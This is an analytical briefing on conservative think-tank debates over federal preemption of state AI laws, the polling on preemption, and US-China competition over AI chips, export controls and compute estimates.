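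A company that sells one product nationwide has to follow every state's AI rules, and a large company can spread its legal costs over far more revenue than a startup can. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 commentary in Fortune, went further, saying that innovation "stops altogether" once compliance costs more than development. Thierer's evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the outcome, including a venture capital firm that invests in startups. His strongest evidence comes from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who signed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 and warned in his signing statement that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition.

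Thierer then argues that a few large states end up setting the rules for the whole country, because companies would rather follow the strictest rule that applies to them than build a different model for each state. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two of them impose their standard on everyone else. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same point to Reason, a libertarian magazine: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

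The conclusion is that Congress should use its constitutional power over interstate commerce to override the states. Thierer's testimony is specific about how much it should override:

- States would lose the power to regulate frontier models, because their officials lack the necessary expertise and classified intelligence. CAISI, the federal testing center, and its parent agency would oversee the models instead.
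- States could no longer require audits or impact assessments meant to catch discrimination before an AI system is in use.
- They would keep their general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and could enforce them after an AI system had hurt someone.
- They could still make rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

He left child safety fairly open and proposed a federal working group to develop common definitions for state laws on it.

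The claim that companies face 50 incompatible state rules conflicts with the claim that one state sets policy for the rest. If every company follows California's rule, there is a single national standard, written by Californians. Either claim could justify preemption, but an office should know which one it is making, because the evidence for each is different.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) tested both claims against earlier technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that Congress should override a single outlier state's rule only when it is badly designed and could realistically become the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food met both conditions, and Congress overrode it within a month after it took effect. In September 2025 they found no state AI law that met both. Colorado's came closest,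 but no other state had copied it.

States have since both loosened and tightened their AI rules. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports that Colorado cut its law back sharply in 2026. But California and New York had enacted frontier-model laws in 2025 that require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois legislators then passed a bill that adds yearly outside audits. These laws mostly build on one another, so a company that met the strictest would probably come close to meeting them all. That weakens the complaint that state laws conflict, but strengthens the complaint that a few states are deciding for everybody.

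The argument about small firms is weakest against frontier-model laws, the ones Thierer most wants to preempt. Few startups train frontier models, so these laws rarely affect them directly. A small company that sells hiring software or a chatbot is much more likely to need a lawyer in several states. Expertise is the better argument for preempting frontier laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who oppose blanket preemption, agree that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development.

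### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Thierer doubted that Congress could quickly agree on a full federal framework. His alternative was a "learning period moratorium", a temporary stop to new AI rules while lawmakers studied which problems needed attention. He suggested the idea in a 2024 paper and drew on a 1998 law, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

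That law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, barred state and local governments from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce. A tax is discriminatory in this sense if it applies to an online purchase but not to the same purchase in a shop. According to a commentary in the Washington Times (2024), Congress first passed the ban for three years. It made the ban permanent in 2016. Thierer describes the law as one of several decisions in the 1990s that let American internet companies grow before governments had decided how to treat them. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* relies on the same precedent.

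The tax act is a useful precedent for Thierer because it shows that Congress can restrict the states without first writing a detailed federal code. The precedent is unusual, though. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempts state law on a technology, it usually supplies a federal rule in exchange.

The act was also narrow. It stopped states from collecting certain taxes but left them free to prosecute online fraud, protect privacy and regulate how internet companies treated their customers. The tax ban cost states some revenue, but a ban on regulating companion chatbots would leave them waiting for Congress or relying on older laws. Thierer argues that the older laws are enough, since fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. That works for familiar offenses, but it is less clear which old law requires a chatbot to respond properly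 when a teenager mentions suicide.

His other precedent, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, restrained federal regulators, not states. It supports the idea of a learning period but doesn't address who should be in charge during it. (Thierer's proposal would have paused new federal AI rules too.) Both laws began as temporary measures, but the three-year tax ban is now permanent, and the spaceflight moratorium runs until 2028, 24 years after Congress passed it. A conservative who suspects that a short pause on state AI laws would become a long one can cite both laws as evidence.

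### What "1,000 bills" counts

In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. This is the best-known number in the debate, and supporters of preemption soon repeated it. Longe and Barkley (2025), writing for the James Madison Institute in Florida, attributed more than 1,000 bills to lawmakers in 45 states, and an industry poll later included the number in its wording.

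The count is accurate enough, but it covers a lot more than regulation, as Frazier and Thierer acknowledge. Their 1,000 includes some federal bills, bills to study how government uses AI, bills to promote the technology and "right to compute" bills that would protect people's access to it. Montana had already passed a "right to compute" bill, which they praised. They say most of the bills would regulate in some way, but they don't give a number. Many legislatures also introduce the same bill in both chambers, so one proposal can count twice.

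Most state AI bills do not become law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found 1,065 state bills in a Vanderbilt University database in August 2025 and noted that very few had been enacted. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, used full-year figures from the tracking service MultiState to report that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025. Only 26 of those laws, or about 2 percent of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies.

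Other trackers report somewhat higher totals because they define an AI law differently. Brennen counted 159 for 2025, and a Stanford report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the total at 150. The Cato Institute, which worries about state regulation, reports more than 160 laws to date and notes that this total includes general studies of AI's effects.

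Hayden also read 276 state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025. Forty-three were budget items, such as money for wildfire forecasting or for a consultant to look for savings in Kansas. He classified only 33, in 12 states, as containing rules specific to companies that develop or deploy AI. That count probably understates what businesses face, because he also lists 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states, many of which create liability for anyone who harms a customer with AI.

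Hayden concludes from this that the states are converging. They share concerns, but a company has to comply with the text of each law, and the texts can differ, as they do for chatbots. Fourteen states enacted a chatbot law in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control, according to Brennen. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and safeguards against self-harm, but Republican-backed bills tend to include stricter age checks and more parental supervision, so an app could comply with one state's law and break another's.

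Brennen's figures also complicate the claim that the number of laws keeps growing. Goodwin reported in June that legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. But by July 1 states had enacted 109 AI laws, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date a year earlier. The kinds of laws changed more than the number. Broad discrimination laws, one of Thierer's two main targets, had nearly collapsed, and frontier laws were advancing slowly in a few Democratic states. Growth came in child safety, data centers and consumer protection, where Republican legislators were as active as Democrats. A Republican member of Congress who votes for broad preemption now may be voting to cancel laws that Republicans in his own state wrote.

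### Heritage's federalists and their successor

A month after the Senate vote, Heritage published its main defense of state authority, *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025). Hodges and Cochrane thought the moratorium failed because it was too long and too broad. It would have restricted the states for ten years, "a lifetime in AI development", and threatened any state law involving algorithms, including privacy and children's safety laws. They wanted states to keep testing ideas and learning from failures.

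They also proposed a voluntary way for companies to avoid the patchwork of state laws. Congress would authorize both the states and the federal government to issue "AI charters". A company that accepted a charter's conditions, such as rules on transparency and child safety, would get some protection from lawsuits. They based the idea on corporate law, which lets a company incorporate in Delaware and do business everywhere. If Elon Musk's xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered.

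That looks less like federalism to California, which would lose control over a product its residents use because a company had picked a Texas charter. The Delaware comparison doesn't quite hold either. Delaware law governs a corporation's internal affairs, such as disputes between shareholders and directors, but a Delaware company that injures a Californian is still subject to California law. Hodges and Cochrane saw the danger that states would compete to offer the weakest charter, and would add minimum federal protections to prevent it. Most of the protection would have to come from those minimums, which Hodges and Cochrane did not specify.

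In December 2025, with Congress again considering preemption, Dorsey (2025) argued for Heritage in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* that federal standards must come before preemption. Dorsey bases this case on winning the AI race, a favorite argument of the other side. In Dorsey's view, winning depends on people using the technology, and China can order its citizens to use it, while the United States has to persuade them. Dorsey cites surveys showing that 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and that three out of four respondents would trust AI more with safeguards such as adequate regulation. Dorsey concludes that preempting state laws with nothing in their place would slow adoption.

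Dorsey's argument is weakest where it links trust to use. People often use products they distrust, such as social media. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted a few weeks earlier for the technology industry, found that 48 percent of voters already used AI tools at least a couple of times a month. What people tell a pollster would raise their trust is also a poor guide to what they will do. The argument may be stronger for businesses, since only about 10 percent had adopted AI according to the census data in the article, but distrust is just one of many reasons a business might wait.

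The proposed order also makes sense because it preserves bargaining power with companies, which have a reason to accept federal standards as long as state laws threaten them. If Congress removes the state laws first, companies get what they wanted and lose that reason. Fu and Phillips-Robins found this pattern in food labeling and car emissions, where industries came to support federal rules once several states had begun to act.

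In the June 2026 backgrounder, Swanson and Richards warn that "ill-considered" and conflicting state laws would make the United States lose its competitive edge. They blame the large number of state proposals on hype and panic, whereas Dorsey had described states as responding to documented harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

The people writing for Heritage changed more than its formal position did. Hodges ran the technology center when he wrote his essay, and Swanson had taken over by the time the backgrounder came out. The texts also conflict less than their tone suggests. Swanson and Richards never call for preemption, and they say Americans should be thankful that the federal system distributes power. Dorsey would accept preemption once federal standards exist. All five authors could support a federal law that protected children and overrode conflicting state rules. They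 would probably disagree about a bill with preemption and no standards, which Dorsey plainly rejects and the backgrounder doesn't address.

### Where the other groups stand

The Institute for Family Studies is less opposed to preemption than its polls might suggest, and would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hayden calls federal preemption a normal part of American government and objects mainly to its breadth. He thinks the versions tech lobbyists favored could have wiped out state laws on social media as well as AI. He prefers a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose preemption language lets states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

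AEI's scholars give their own views, and those Thierer cites tend to agree with him. His 2025 filing uses Will Rinehart's argument that the best AI law may be one that already exists, and Daniel Lyons's warning that mandates on how companies design their products threaten American leadership in AI. Both support light regulation, but neither requires Congress to override the states, since much of the existing law Rinehart has in mind could be state law.

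American Compass and AFPI both believe AI companies need rules, but that doesn't determine who should write them. Joel Thayer's proposals for AFPI, such as age verification and parental oversight of AI companions, could become federal or state law. American Compass's concern for family and community gives it common ground with the states that regulate chatbots. But it also wants government to act for national ends, so it could just as easily prefer one strict federal statute. An office can't predict from its general philosophy how it would judge a particular preemption clause.

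The Cato Institute endorsed limited preemption in March 2026, when the White House released a legislative framework. The framework would give Congress authority over how companies develop AI and leave states free to protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centers go. In its commentary, Cato broadly approved of the framework and contrasted it with Blackburn's plan, which it considered heavy-handed. Its main concern was that age checks might be impossible without invading users' privacy.

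### The January 2026 letter

On January 28, 2026, 43 people, nearly all signing for an organization, sent Congress a letter organized by Americans for Prosperity. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), supported "a targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws" specific to AI. The signers argued, as Thierer does, that a few states could set national policy, that compliance costs would raise consumer prices, and that startups would suffer most. Thierer and Chilson both signed.

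Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and 11 state or regional think tanks, from the Goldwater Institute in Arizona to the Mackinac Center in Michigan, also signed the letter. Those 11 are the most interesting signers, since groups that work on state policy had some reason to defend state power. The list is a little less broad than it looks, because the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America belong to the same Koch network as Americans for Prosperity. Three of the signers, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice, are trade groups for technology companies, including some of the large firms that, according to the letter, can absorb the costs of state regulation. If state laws protected those firms from competitors, the firms would have less reason to oppose them.

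Heritage, AEI, Cato, AFPI, American Compass, the Institute for Family Studies and the Foundation for American Innovation did not sign the letter. That doesn't mean they all opposed it, since AEI takes no institutional positions and Cato endorsed limited preemption two months later. But the letter doesn't represent conservative opinion as a whole, because most of the right's largest think tanks and all of its national-conservative ones did not sign.

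The signers did not name the state laws they wanted to preempt, say how long "temporary" would be or describe the national framework that should follow. They emphasized that existing laws would still apply and that they did not want to leave AI unregulated. They did not mention children, although one signer leads Stop Child Predators and child safety had been the main conservative objection for months. The vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it gives a drafter little to use. The letter also reverses Dorsey's order by putting preemption first and the standards later.

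Opponents had also organized letters. During the fight over the 2025 defense bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI regulation, publicized one from faith leaders who wrote that a ban on state laws "would not create order" but silence. Longe and Barkley had dismissed earlier opposition from 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general as an effort to protect their own authority. Some of those officials surely were protecting it, but that doesn't show that the laws they defended were bad.

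### Why R Street turned down a deal

By June 2026 the obvious compromise was for Congress to pass both the child-safety laws that social conservatives wanted and the preemption that free-market groups wanted. The Obernolte–Trahan draft had just paired preemption with safety audits, although Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Press reports then suggested that the White House was considering a separate bargain, in which tech companies would back a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption.

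The R Street Institute opposed it within days. In *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Thierer objected to the bills in the rumored package. The Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty to protect minors from harms that include anxiety and depression. Withrow and Thierer argued that this would let the Federal Trade Commission decide which speech is harmful. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Withrow and Thierer argued that both bills violate the First Amendment.

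They also doubted that the companies would get much in return for their support. They expected "Swiss cheese" preemption, with so many exceptions that existing state laws would survive, states would pass new ones, and Congress would add federal mandates.

Their constitutional argument has some support. A federal judge blocked Texas's app-store law in December 2025. But six months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld another Texas law, which requires pornography sites to check ages, so their claim that such laws are unconstitutional is still a prediction.

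R Street sounded more flexible in late 2025, when its *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* suggested that Congress could address model safety, chatbots and child safety along with preemption. The two positions are consistent if R Street accepts child-safety provisions in general but objects to these. Still, the June article makes clear that R Street wants a single national rule only if it is light, and would rather tolerate the patchwork of state laws for now than accept national age checks. AFPI wants such checks, so a compromise that satisfied Thayer would lose Thierer's support, even though a Republican office might ask both for advice on the same bill.

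### What the polls measured

Both sides say the public agrees with them, and both have polls to prove it.

In November 2025, when House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill (the NDAA), the Institute for Family Studies and the polling firm YouGov asked voters whether they supported or opposed Congress using "a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The institute's *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that 57 percent opposed it, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. The institute did not print the sample size, and its press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), offers the full methodology only on request.

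Among Trump voters, who matter most to a Republican member, 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favor and 32 percent were unsure. Opponents outnumbered supporters but were not a majority, so the institute's summary is wrong to claim "majorities across parties". Among Harris voters, 70 percent were opposed.

The question also asks about two things at once, and some people may dislike attaching any unrelated provision to a military bill. An earlier survey suggests that this made little difference. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, by Toscano and Bailey, reports a June 2025 survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, in which 55 percent opposed the original moratorium and 18 percent favored it.

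TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, hired Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025. The voters had to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no option to say they were unsure. Seventy-one percent chose the national policy.

The interviewers then read respondents more than a dozen questions and statements on subjects such as startups, jobs and China, nearly all favorable to a national standard. One question included a single sentence arguing the states' side. When the pollsters repeated the original choice, support for a national policy had risen only to 75 percent. Since the arguments barely changed the result, most of the difference from the family institute's result probably comes from the choice respondents were offered. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes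 Toplines Document* (2025) reports nearly the same split, 76 to 24, from an earlier survey.

Polls that mention children, by contrast, push respondents toward opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70 percent of voters, including 68 percent of Republicans, thought Congress should not ban state AI and tech rules because a ban could roll back protections for young people. YouGov asked a plainer question in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025), and neither side won a majority.

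| Poll | Who answered | What the question put to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | A ban on state rules could roll back protections for children | 70% against a ban |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Voters, number unpublished | Congress would "block states" through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| YouGov, November 2025 | 14,928 adults | The federal government would block states from passing their own AI laws | No majority |
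| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |

The results don't really contradict one another. "Block" suggests that people will lose something, and the question mentions nothing they would get in return. "A single national policy" implies a replacement, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain. Someone could sensibly oppose blocking state laws and support a single national policy, which is roughly Dorsey's position.

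Dorsey nevertheless quoted only the family institute's side of the evidence. The Heritage article cites the 57 percent figure and a finding that 90 percent of voters wanted Congress to put protecting children from chatbots ahead of advancing and subsidizing the AI industry. The institute counts the second survey among its polls on preemption, although preemption isn't a subsidy and few people would put an industry ahead of protecting children.

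The polls did not cover the compromise that Congress was weighing by late 2026, a federal minimum that states could exceed. TechNet's poll came closest. Its result should concern TechNet's members a little, because 70 percent of voters agreed that companies operating in several states would need national standards, and that such standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

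## What their papers say about competition with China

Both sides of the fight over state AI laws say they are trying to beat China. Adam Thierer cites this goal in asking Congress to override the states, and Autumn Dorsey cites it in asking Congress to write federal standards first. Nearly every right-of-center organization that works on AI starts from the same goal, but they propose conflicting policies, so an aide learns very little about a bill from hearing that it "helps China."

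The groups disagree partly because they define winning differently. For some, it means having the most computing power, while for others it means having the freest companies or the most users, at home or abroad.

### Rules at home

The free-market groups think domestic regulation could make the United States lose to China. In April, Thierer (2025) told a House Science subcommittee that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. Three months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-source model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. Thierer concluded that "we're not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with export controls. He wanted the country to race ahead instead, with more energy, more foreign engineers, open-source models and a federal law to preempt or pause almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. In July, the R Street Institute's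 *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* warned that America would lose the race unless Congress acted.

The Abundance Institute's writers agree. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) told the White House that China was "poised to take the lead" if America stumbled. They suggested that agencies withhold some federal money from states with restrictive AI laws. They also wanted new power plants and large electricity users to get a grid connection within a year. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. He was much calmer than Thierer about DeepSeek and used it as an example of how rivals put pressure on the leading companies.

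The point about energy is good, since China can generate several times as much electricity as the United States. DeepSeek is weaker support for the point about regulation. The company released R1 before any state had enacted a frontier-model law, so state rules can't explain how China caught up. Chinese developers also work under heavy rules, and Thierer himself notes that DeepSeek censors R1 to satisfy the Communist Party.

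Longe and Barkley add that America's competitors give their companies one clear set of rules, but this only supports having a single set of rules, which could be strict. State laws may still slow American companies in the future. Thierer and Chilson support that prediction mainly with counts of pending bills, which are little help in estimating how many months of progress companies would lose.

### "Stop Selling the Rope"

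In a fall 2025 paper, *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, American Compass argued that the United States could lose the AI competition with China by selling it the hardware. The group wants to end all sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

American Compass's main argument is an analogy with industries the United States has already lost. In 2000 the Clinton White House promised that China's entry into the World Trade Organization would let Americans help build China's information infrastructure, and 200 technology executives endorsed the deal. According to American Compass, China then followed the same steps in one industry after another. It acquired foreign technology through joint ventures or forced transfers, developed its own version, used subsidies to destroy foreign competitors and used its dominance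 as political leverage. China held over 80 percent of the solar panel market by 2021. It also makes 75 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

American Compass argues that Beijing lets foreign companies in only until it can replace them. Executives now say that chip sales will keep China "addicted" to American technology, and American Compass replies that executives said much the same in 1999.

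The analogy fits chipmaking machines better than it fits chips. A country that buys the machines can learn to run a factory, but it learns much less from buying a finished Nvidia chip, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the chip with equipment China mostly cannot get. American Compass separately argues that finished chips would serve as a "bridge" by giving Chinese developers computing power until Huawei can supply it. That worry is reasonable, but the history of solar panels does little to support it.

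The paper recommends five measures:

1. Ban sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, including sales through shell companies and remote access to chips in other countries.
2. Ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, including the deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines that print circuits onto silicon. If the Netherlands and Japan did not go along, Washington would use a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology.
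3. Give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Smugglers' profits in just three reported cases came to more than double its yearly budget for that work.
4. Require controlled chips and machines to report where they are.
5. Set up a confidential channel for people who want to report smuggling.

The last three would also help an office that wants to keep selling China some chips, since any limit needs enforcement.

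### Who else wants chip controls

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the R Street Institute both told the White House in 2025 that export controls had not held China back as intended, but they came to favor different remedies. R Street recommended outcompeting China and warned against "overreach" on controls, though it accepted that some limits on hardware would remain. FAI's *Developing an AI Action Plan* complained that companies in the region were reselling restricted chips into China, and FAI has since campaigned for tighter controls.

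On August 27, 2026, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, Heritage's lobbying arm, asked House leaders to include several chip bills in the annual defense bill. Their letter, FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), cited reports that the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had trained it on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly in China.

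A month earlier, Bret Swanson of Heritage had used the Chinese model Kimi K3 to argue that Washington gains little by restricting access to American models, because Chinese ones soon match them. If the reports about its training are right, Kimi K3 also shows how much Chinese developers depend on American chips. Both points can be true because releasing models and selling chips are separate issues.

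Heritage's Asia specialists had opposed chip sales well before that letter. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) answered Nvidia's arguments one at a time. They stressed that chips are scarce, so filling a Chinese order uses factory capacity that American companies want. They also lowered expectations for controls, which they wrote "were never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely" and only need to prolong the American lead through a critical period.

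AEI's China scholars oppose the sales too, but the most detailed case came from Hudson's David Feith (2026) in June, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith, who handled technology and national security at the National Security Council, thinks the contest will probably turn on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Much of his testimony is a list of leaks:

- The administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July and then approved the stronger H200 in December.
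- Chinese companies legally rent American chips in other countries through the cloud.
- A gap in the rules apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia buy Blackwells for months, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on May 31, 2026.
- Chinese developers copy American models through "distillation", in which they query a model at scale and train their own on its answers.

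Feith also had an answer for free-market Republicans, who might see export controls as just another regulation. He argued that a country can keep rules light at home without having to arm its adversaries: "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union." A member could therefore agree with Thierer about state laws and with Feith about chips. Their disagreement over whether controls can hold China back is more about fact than conservative principle.

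### Distrust at home

In the December 2025 article for Heritage, Dorsey argues that Americans will not use AI they distrust, and rejects the free-market argument: "China isn't going to beat us because they have less AI oversight."

Thierer also thinks the widespread use of AI is essential to beating China, but he thinks regulation is the obstacle, whereas Dorsey blames a lack of regulation.

The article gives two very different figures for what would be lost if adoption is slow. The first comes from research in which generative AI raised workers' productivity by 66 percent, which Dorsey equates to 47 years of normal growth. The second is an estimate that AI will add 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035, or about $438 billion. The 66 percent can only describe particular workers or tasks, because a gain that large across the economy would raise GDP by far more than 1.5 percent. The smaller number is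 safer to use in a speech. Dorsey doesn't discuss chip sales, so the article is compatible with any position on them.

### Exporting the American stack

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* defines winning as becoming the world's default supplier of AI. The goal is to sell other countries the whole "stack", from power supply and data centers to chips, models and applications.

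The argument depends on network effects, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people build on it. AFPI's best example is cellphone standards. The American standard, CDMA, was technically better, but Europe's GSM signed up more companies and had over 90 percent of the market by 2014. AFPI sees the same thing starting in Africa, where the largest smartphone company, Transsion, has built DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models into its phones. AFPI says over 40 percent of African smartphone users now get Chinese AI by default.

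President Trump created a program in July 2025 to support exports of this kind, and AFPI wants to give it more money. Under AFPI's proposal, two federal finance agencies would reserve up to a quarter of their lending and investment limits, about $75 billion, for the program. This is industrial policy, and Thierer had told Congress that costly, poorly targeted industrial policy would not beat China.

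AFPI opposes selling the AI stack to China. It would ban exports of DUV immersion chipmaking machines to the country and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. As an example, it cites a data center in Malaysia where ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has used 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

These two halves of the plan conflict. Nvidia's case for selling to China also relies on network effects, and every new data center in Southeast Asia is another place where Chinese companies could rent or divert chips. AFPI would therefore attach conditions to the exports, requiring chips to report their location and large data centers to verify who their customers are. The plan's success depends mostly on the Commerce Department's ability to check compliance, and both AFPI and Feith describe the department's enforcement as weak.

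### Free-market groups against chip controls

Several free-market groups reject the idea that selling chips to China would make the United States lose the AI race. In 2025 many of them campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them.

In Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?*, Mario Ottero argues that foreign chip sales pay for the next design, because the first copy of a new design costs billions of dollars and each further copy costs little. He adds that if American companies leave a market, others will fill it. He would keep only narrow export restrictions against clear security threats.

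Digital Liberty, a project of Americans for Tax Reform, goes further in *Why the GAIN Act Is a Net Loss for U.S. Technology*, a November 2025 op-ed in RealClearMarkets. It agrees that America "must beat the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but says the country has to choose between keeping its technology from China and dominating the world market. AFPI's plan is meant to do both. The choice seems less stark than Digital Liberty suggests, because American companies can sell to most of the world without selling to China.

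The revenue argument is also weaker during a shortage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", and a company that can sell every chip it makes loses little revenue when it can't sell to one customer. If supply catches up with demand, Ottero's point will matter more.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, takes a middle position. Its paper *The GAIN AI Act in Context* recommended replacing broad restrictions with narrow ones. By the summer of 2026, the think tank had concluded in *Beyond Chips* that controls can slow China but not stop it, and that the real question was how to make them work.

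These groups disagree less about limiting sales of chipmaking equipment to China than about limiting sales of chips. American Compass, AFPI and Feith all want tighter limits on equipment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2025), thinks broad chip bans are hastening China's rise, but it still wants to keep the limits that Washington arranged with Japan and the Netherlands on selling China the most advanced machines. An office that wants a China policy its usual advisers can agree on could start with limits on equipment.

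### What the compute figures measure

Supporters of chip controls often cite the American lead in compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Feith told senators that American companies would produce chips with the processing power of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026. He put the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, which would make American output 43 to 111 times as large.

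American Compass used figures for 2025. It started with 3.67 million B300-equivalents and multiplied by five, because one B300 is roughly five times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. That gives about 18 million 910C-equivalents, against about 800,000 chips from Huawei, or a ratio of about 23. (Some of the 800,000 were an older, weaker model, so the true gap was a little larger.)

Feith and American Compass both took their American totals from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports chip controls, so their figures do not confirm each other. Both totals appear in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Much of the apparent doubling of the American lead between 2025 and 2026 comes from the choice of estimate for Huawei. American Compass took its Huawei count from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which gave the highest of five estimates that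 IFP collected for 2025. Across all five, the American lead that year ranged from 25 to 1 to 92 to 1.

Feith's figures for Huawei are also dated. They were forecasts from October 2025, and the lowest assumed that Huawei's output would fall because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The research group Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It puts their combined computing power at the equivalent of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and that of Nvidia's own output at 23 million, about 26 times as much.

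The estimates use different methods, which affects the results. In a separate estimate, IFP found that the American lead for 2026 could be 21 to 1 or 49 to 1, depending only on the numerical precision at which it measured Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also leaves out chips from Google and Amazon, and including them would widen the gap. Huawei is far behind on all of these measures, but anyone who cites "111 times" in a speech is relying on an old forecast.

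All of these ratios compare what each side manufactures rather than what it can use, and smuggling makes the biggest difference between the two. IFP assumes that American buyers get three quarters of the chips American companies make and other countries get the rest. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. If smugglers took 4 percent of American output, they would add about 276,000 B300-equivalents to the 167,000 that China makes itself, and the ratio would fall to about 11.

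Digital Liberty's *Trump is (slowly) fixing Biden's mistakes on chips* calls smuggling "an overstated problem", partly because advanced AI systems are so large. But in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. Feith also cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

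Rented chips are missing too. The 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia count as American production, although ByteDance was using them.

The ratios also cover only one year's output, and China already owns chips from earlier years. Oren Cass of American Compass, who made the argument at a House Foreign Affairs hearing in January 2026, gives figures for all the AI computing power in each country. By his figures, the American share rose from 51 to 74 percent after the chip ban of October 2022 while China's fell from 33 to 14 percent, which gives the United States a lead of about 5 to 1.

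Cass credits the controls, but American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, noted that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion this year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

| Measure | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2025, US companies and Huawei | American Compass | About 23 to 1 |
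| Output in 2026, US companies and Huawei | Feith | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | Epoch AI | About 26 to 1 |
| New compute each country obtains in 2026, no smuggling | IFP | 31 to 1 |
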